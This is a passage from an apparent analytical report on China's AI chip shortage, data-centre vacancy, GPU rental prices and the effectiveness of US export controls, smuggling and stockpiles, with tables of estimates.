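Small centres should suit inference well, so the first mismatch, as Zheng put it, does not explain why they stayed idle. The obstacle is more often their chips. A 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's model takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, before any caches. One server can hold it with eight H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, or eight H20s, which have 768. Eight A100s or H100s have 640 gigabytes and eight Huawei 910Bs have 512, so the model needs at least two of those servers and a good network between them. A server with eight RTX 4090 gaming cards has only 192 gigabytes. Such servers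 can still run smaller models, but companies were not rationing those.

Rents for weaker hardware reflect these limits. In July, SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* described a buyer's market in which having to move the equipment made it harder for owners to get out. It put the rent of a server with Huawei's 910B2 chips at 13,500 yuan a month. That was less than a fifth of the rent for an H100 server. The 910B has about a third of the H100's arithmetic speed on paper, so customers were paying roughly half as much for the same nominal speed. Owners had to offer this discount because customers would need to adapt software and because the servers were in the wrong place.

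Buyers evidently wanted new Chinese chips that could run current models, as well as the scarce American ones. The idle Chinese chips were mostly older. The Chinese chipmaker Cambricon doubled its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*, and has adapted its software to the main Chinese open models. Gaming cards also did better than their small memory would suggest. SMM's *4090 Market Differentiation Evident* (2026) reported rents of around 7,000 yuan a month in July, up from about 6,000 the previous October, with large clusters out of stock. It also warned against confusing the market rent with the price of leftover servers that data centres wanted to clear, so some were still idle.

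Even H100s seem to have been hard to get in quantity. In July two buyers each asked for 128 H100 servers (1,024 chips), and suppliers doubted the requests were genuine, according to SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity*. Brokers may have been testing the market or passing on one customer's request twice. At about that time, SMM listed 32 servers available in Inner Mongolia and 64 due in Xinjiang in August. Together these would have been 32 servers short of either request, and they were too far apart to train a model as one cluster.

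These listings also suggest that distance mattered less than it had in 2024. The Inner Mongolia servers cost more to rent than the one in Zhejiang, on the prosperous east coast. In western China, the highest quote for a server with RTX 5090 gaming cards was 16,000 yuan, compared with 11,500 yuan at a data centre in the south. A few asking prices can't establish a pattern, but customers seem willing to accept a remote site with the right chips when those chips are scarce.

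Changes in demand over the day are harder to overcome. An operator whose users need 1,000 chips in the evening and 300 at night has to own 1,000, so 700 sit idle at night. Another company can't use them to relieve its own evening peak. Lower night prices would attract work that can wait, such as processing documents in bulk, and Sun Tianyin, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested at the summit that operators move flexible tasks to other times and sites. That would raise utilisation, but it wouldn't add chips at the busiest hour, when the companies were turning customers away.

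Zheng proposed measuring how many chips an operator has installed, how many it has allocated to customers and how many are steadily doing productive work, giving the most weight to the last. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for a year but needs three months to get its software running on them, the chips are fully allocated but produce nothing useful for a quarter of the year. Zheng therefore also wanted to judge suppliers by how many days pass between signing a contract and the first stable production task. Older government-backed centres with unfamiliar chips would do badly on that measure.

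High rents brought some idle chips back into use. By the end of July, several operators and large platforms were taking over scattered Nvidia chips from small data centres, then combining and subletting them, according to SMM's *NVIDIA GPU 부족으로 전대 물결 촉발, 분산 자원 통합이 주류로 부상* (2026). SMM thought this would ease the shortage for a while but make it harder to provide consistent, reliable service. It also expected clusters of Huawei's new Ascend 950 to bring relief in the last quarter. H100 rents had still risen by November, whether or not those clusters arrived on time.

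### Empty halls and idle chips

Reports that China's data centres are empty often refer to vacant data halls, which have power, cooling and racks but no servers, rather than to idle chips, which are installed in servers but unused. A vacant hall has no computing capacity until a tenant installs servers, and those servers require the chips that Chinese companies could not get.

In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centers, building by building, for SemiAnalysis. These have a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, second only to the 56 gigawatts in the United States. Operators have scheduled about 20 gigawatts more and announced a further 30. Earlier estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15, so vacancy rates based on them are unreliable.

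The count showed high vacancy despite a shortage of AI capacity. According to the study, this mismatch stems from the industry's history. Chinese landlords built most of their older halls to rent racks in small lots to many customers. These racks often supply only a few kilowatts each, while one server with eight H100s draws about 10. AI companies want whole buildings with more power per rack. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. Chinese builders can finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, so a large tenant can order a new one instead of adapting an old hall.

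AI chips accounted for a fairly small part of the 24 gigawatts. China had a little over four million of the main types at the end of 2025. Even if each drew as much power as an H100 and its share of the server, they would have needed about 5 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Most of the remaining capacity was for ordinary servers or stood empty, so the national vacancy rate could be high even if every AI chip in the country was in use.

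Everlyn and colleagues found that data-centre developers competed heavily on price in 2026, while the rent for H100 servers rose. Companies still built and filled new AI data centres despite the vacancies and the chip shortage. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu more than doubled their combined capital spending to $20 billion in the second quarter, and all three spent more cash than they generated.

### Falling rents abroad in November 2026

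On 30 November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to the summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里* (2026). Three days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented.

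The excess was in the United States, and the examples are all Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot lawfully import. The causes were higher borrowing costs, delays in building data centres, and the US export rule of November, which left sellers with servers they had meant to use for Chinese customers abroad.

The fall was also smaller on other measures. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10 per cent in November, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). Short-term rents for the B200 were still 28 per cent higher in November than in May, according to figures from the research firm Silicon Data cited in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. In mid-November Nvidia told investors that some customers renewing multi-year contracts for its Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, were paying up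 to twice the old price.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out Blackwell chips, said that rents were falling only for clusters of up to about 5,000 chips without very fast networks, and were still rising sharply for large, well-connected clusters. He had a financial interest in saying so, but SpaceX had itself cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. If he was right, the American market was dividing by cluster size, much as the Chinese market had.

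Chinese companies can gain little from the lower rents, because the November rule limits all the Chinese-owned customers of a foreign data centre to about 330 B300s combined. A start-up that wants a hundred chips could still rent them cheaply in Malaysia, but ByteDance could not rent the tens of thousands it needs.

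## What the stockpile and the surplus imply for export controls

Opponents of US export controls cite China's idle data centres and smuggled chips as proof that the controls have failed, while supporters cite both as reasons to tighten the controls. The case against the controls rests mainly on four arguments, which aren't all consistent with each other. For example, if China had chips to spare, nobody there would have paid smugglers six times the US price for a server.

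### Do idle chips show that the controls don't bind?

An export control binds if it leaves buyers with fewer chips than they would otherwise have. One argument that the controls on China did not bind is that Chinese data centres left many AI chips unused, whereas a country short of chips would have used them. On this view, Chinese developers must have had enough chips, and the controls reduced Nvidia's sales without slowing China down.

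According to CSIS, many commentators in the United States and China took DeepSeek's efficient models as evidence that the controls had failed and that good models don't need huge numbers of leading chips. CSIS sees some merit in the first claim but rejects the second. Somala agrees that China had overcapacity and that the controls did little to limit inference, but concludes that Washington should tighten them.

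The argument's weak point is its assumption that one AI chip can replace another. Much of the idle hardware was in small data centres, far from customers or dependent on unfamiliar software, while the leading developers wanted thousands of similar chips in one place. IFP reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to McGuire, DeepSeek again named computing power as its main constraint in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. Chinese developers have reasons to say this whether or not it is true, since it excuses any lag behind American rivals and may encourage Washington to relax the rules.

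Prices are better evidence of whether the controls make chips scarce, because a scarce chip should cost more in China than elsewhere. In 2024 an A100 server rented for 40 per cent less in China than in the United States, and in spring 2026 H100s still rented for no more in China than abroad, so the controls were evidently not making these older chips scarce to rent. But in November 2026 a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips sold in China for up to six times its US price, so the controls restrict the supply of new chips much more tightly than that of old ones.

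Somala estimates that export controls take one to two years to have their full effect, because companies go on using the chips they bought beforehand. The main restrictions on training chips date from October 2023, so supporters of the controls should have expected a surplus in 2024. Supporters could blame any failure on this delay for a while, but the shortage did arrive in 2026, roughly on schedule. Rising demand for AI also contributed to the shortage, and it pushed up the price of renting chips outside China too.

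The gap is clearest at the largest sites. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Idle chips spread across dozens of small centres do not narrow that gap.

### Are inference chips safe to sell?

The US government's October 2023 rule limited chips' arithmetic speed but not their memory speed. The government reasoned that the controls should stop China from training the most advanced models, and that a chip like the H20 trains models slowly. If running a finished model does little to help a country build the next one, selling H20s earns Nvidia money at little risk.

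The H20 is indeed a poor training chip. Critics instead attack the idea that running models contributes little to developing them. IFP lists several ways in which it does:

- Models write synthetic data on which developers train other models.
- Reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference.
- Reasoning models give better answers when they can use more computing power on each question.

Gao and colleagues' measurements have since supported the point about reinforcement learning, for which several Chinese teams already use H20s.

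Somala adds that AI systems can do AI research. A laboratory with twice the inference capacity can run twice as many of them at once, and their discoveries may improve the next generation, so a small early lead could grow. This was largely a forecast when Somala wrote in 2025, but AI companies have since come to rely heavily on such tools. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

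Inference capacity also limits how widely a country and its military can use its models. The Chinese military uses models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and running a finished model requires inference chips but no training cluster.

Chinese companies ordered about 1.33 million H20s in early 2025 and received about 380,000 before the US ban in April, leaving some 950,000 undelivered. Processing China's reported total of 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 would have taken roughly 930,000 H20s. The undelivered chips could therefore have handled about as much work as all the country's models were doing when Zhipu and others began to turn customers away. Washington did not cause all of the shortfall, because Beijing was discouraging H20 purchases by August 2025, but the buyers had wanted most of the chips by the end of May.

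The H20 is slow at reading the long histories that agents rely on, which weakens IFP's case for banning it. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power particularly for this kind of long-context work. The H200 is much better at it, so IFP's reasons for banning the H20 apply more strongly to the H200. Washington eased its licensing policy for the H200 in January 2026.

IFP proposed that the export rules also measure memory speed. The January 2026 rule does, but its ceiling on memory speed is too high to restrict either the H20 or the H200.

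### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang was this argument's best-known advocate while he ran Nvidia. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Trump administration likewise said that H200 sales would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up. Their case requires three things to be true:

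- Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them and buy fewer Chinese ones.
- Chinese chipmakers will improve more slowly without those customers.
- Slowing the chipmakers down is worth more to the United States than denying China the computing power.

McGuire replies, in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity, not customers. The controls on chipmaking equipment keep SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, on an old production process, and fast memory is also scarce. More orders would not solve either problem. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, the total computing power of its annual output would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the companies'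 published plans imply that it will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

McGuire also estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. If four companies had split the chips equally and each had put its share in one place, each could have had a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest operating in late 2025.

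The reply is strong for the next few years but weaker in the longer term, because money from customers helps pay for better factories and software. CSIS takes this possibility more seriously. It reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS concludes that export controls can slow such efforts but not stop them. But developers were slow to switch to Chinese chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware was known, CNAS found that only two were trained on Chinese chips.

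Beijing's purchase limits are the best available test of both sides' arguments. Chinese officials feared that large imports would hold back domestic chipmakers, so they evidently believe, as Huang argued, that Nvidia's presence hurts Huawei. But the limits also make his policy unworkable, because the United States cannot create dependence by offering more chips if Beijing decides how many enter. Beijing admitted only a few H200s, for training, and kept the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers.

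McGuire's account is also hard to reconcile with the same evidence. In December 2025 he wrote that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington then approved the much better H200, and Beijing still kept nearly all of them out. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but a simpler explanation is that it was protecting domestic industry. McGuire also feared that China would receive three million H200s, but Nvidia had probably sold it about 100,000 by late October 2026.

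Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) cites Chinese experts who say that American pressure could speed up the switch to domestic chips. The newspaper is state-run, and this warning would serve Beijing's interests even if it were false. Beijing was already pushing companies to use Chinese chips while Washington was approving exports, so relaxing the controls would not necessarily slow the switch.

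Nvidia has since stopped acting on Huang's argument. On 17 November 2026, days after Huang resigned, the company disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. The US government still accepts part of the argument. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau, said that month that the United States was committed to promoting American technology around the world, even as it restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in third countries. According to the bureau, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. That suggests the Commerce Department, where the bureau's head had pressed for faster H200 approvals, no longer controlled the policy.

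### Does smuggling make the controls pointless?

If smugglers can deliver whatever chips Chinese companies will pay for, the controls only raise their price and enrich the middlemen. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from supporters of the controls. CNAS says smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly, but concludes that the government should enforce them better.

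The usual reply is that smuggling is expensive and small in scale, and that it leaves buyers without support. The expense is the easiest of these to show. At the November 2026 peak of $3.4 million for a B300 server, $1 billion would have bought about 290 servers in China, compared with about 1,800 at the US price. Older chips also sell at a premium. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), a university procurement notice in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells such chips for $25,000. The notice does not show how the cards entered China, but a buyer who could easily get them legally would hardly have paid that much.

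The lack of support for smuggled chips is more a nuisance than a barrier, except in large training clusters. The claim about the scale of smuggling is the least certain. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10 per cent. For inference capacity, the range was 1 to 30 per cent, with a median of 6 per cent. Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's total computing power by the end of 2025.

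Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That came to at least 12 million H100e at the end of 2025. As a rough comparison, if China had received a fifth of that, it would have had 2.4 million H100e of Nvidia chips.

| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled H100e | All Nvidia H100e in China | Share of the 2.4 million |
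|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 0.29 million | 0.7 million | 31 per cent |
| Median | 0.66 million | 1.1 million | 46 per cent |
| High end | 1.59 million | 2.0 million | 85 per cent |

At the median estimate, the controls more than halved the Nvidia computing power that China would have had. At the high estimate, smuggling and lawful sales together replaced most of what the controls took away, and the reply about scale nearly fails. The comparison is crude because it uses China's share of revenue to stand in for its share of computing power, and that share might have changed without the controls. A starting share of 25 per cent would make the controls look more effective in every row.

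The amount of smuggling depends partly on enforcement, so even the high estimate doesn't make the controls pointless. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported deals, while the bureau had $55 million a year for export enforcement. CNAS recommended raising the bureau's whole budget by 64 per cent, to $313 million, and requiring software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China. Regular checks with this software would mean inspectors no longer had to rely on counting servers in a warehouse, where the accused in the Supermicro case allegedly set out replicas.

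### How a stockpile loses value

A stockpile's share of the world's computing power shrinks as everyone else buys more chips. At the end of 2025, China held about 1.1 million H100e of Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, while the world had about 20 million H100e of AI chips in total. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13.3 million of the 20 million were new that year. It also estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If that rate continues for two years and China's Nvidia stock stays the same, China's shares would be as follows.

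| End of year | Added during the year (million H100e) | World total (million H100e) | Share of a fixed 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 5.5 per cent |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 2.1 per cent |
| 2027 | 83.3 | 136.7 | 0.8 per cent |

The stock loses about 85 per cent of its share even if no chips fail. If annual additions only doubled each year, the share would still fall to 1.1 per cent. To hold its share at 5.5 per cent, China would have to acquire Nvidia chips equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s in 2026 and 4.6 million in 2027. By late October 2026, Nvidia had sold China about 100,000 H200s.

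Somala argues that old chips keep their value longer for inference than for training because memory speed has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, at about 1.6-fold every two years compared with threefold. The H100 fits this pattern closely, with 1.7 times the A100's memory speed and 3.2 times its arithmetic speed. But the B200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory speed and 2.3 times its arithmetic speed, so the H100 fell behind about equally on both. Connections between chips have also improved. The world's total inference capacity is growing faster by Epoch AI's index, which counts arithmetic speed, memory speed and connections between chips, than by arithmetic speed alone, so the H20s' share of it may also fall faster.

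New products also replace old ones quickly. By early 2026, the B300 accounted for most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia has since started shipping the B300's successor, Rubin.

Wear matters much less. One Chinese executive estimated that a cluster of 1,000 chips has a failure every 20 days, or about 18 a year. If every failure destroyed a chip, the cluster would lose less than 2 per cent of its chips a year. The actual loss would be smaller, because many faults are in cables or software. The failure rate may be higher for smuggled chips and will probably rise as chips age.

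The cost of powering a chip depends on the work it does. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the A100 uses about 1.8 times as much electricity for the same amount of arithmetic. The H20 also draws 400 watts. It uses nearly four times as much electricity as the H100 for the same arithmetic, but only half as much for the same memory bandwidth. Electricity is cheap enough that owners would keep running all of these chips while chips are scarce. The eight chips in an A100 server use about 1,000 yuan of electricity a month, even at eastern China's higher prices. Old chips become a burden mainly where a data centre has run out of power and could replace them with newer ones.

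Chip prices in China can rise even as the country's share of world computing capacity falls. The price of an A100 server there tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026 because buyers could not get enough of anything better. A company that stockpiled early may have made a good investment even while China's position weakened.

### What a stockpile still buys

A stockpile lets companies keep working while domestic chipmakers expand. China's Nvidia chips, which total 1.1 million H100e, equal nearly two years of Huawei's production at the 2025 rate, assuming Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, each as fast as the Ascend 910C. But Huawei does not plan to release a chip better than the H200 until the last quarter of 2027, and McGuire expects it to be widely available only in 2028. An H20 delivered just before the April 2025 ban would be about three years old by then.

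Chipmakers can also stockpile components. Plans to restrict exports of fast memory leaked nearly six months before the US government acted in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply, according to IFP. But the H20 restriction took effect at once, and Chinese companies received only about 30 per cent of the chips they had ordered. How long a stockpile can delay the effect of a restriction therefore depends heavily on how much warning buyers get.

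The time is also useful because software improves. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods make computing power about three times as productive each year. After two years, the same chips could do work that once needed nine times as many. American companies also benefit from better methods and apply them to far more chips, so a developer with a fixed stock can reach today's level later but will struggle to take the lead. Demand may also grow faster than efficiency. China's token use rose by more than 40 per cent in the first three months of 2026, a pace that would nearly quadruple it in a year.

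So far, Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the leaders, even though they have faced export controls since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best model with downloadable weights at cybersecurity and matched what the best closed models could do six to seven months earlier. Stockpiled chips explain only part of this, since Chinese companies also rented chips abroad and bought smuggled ones.
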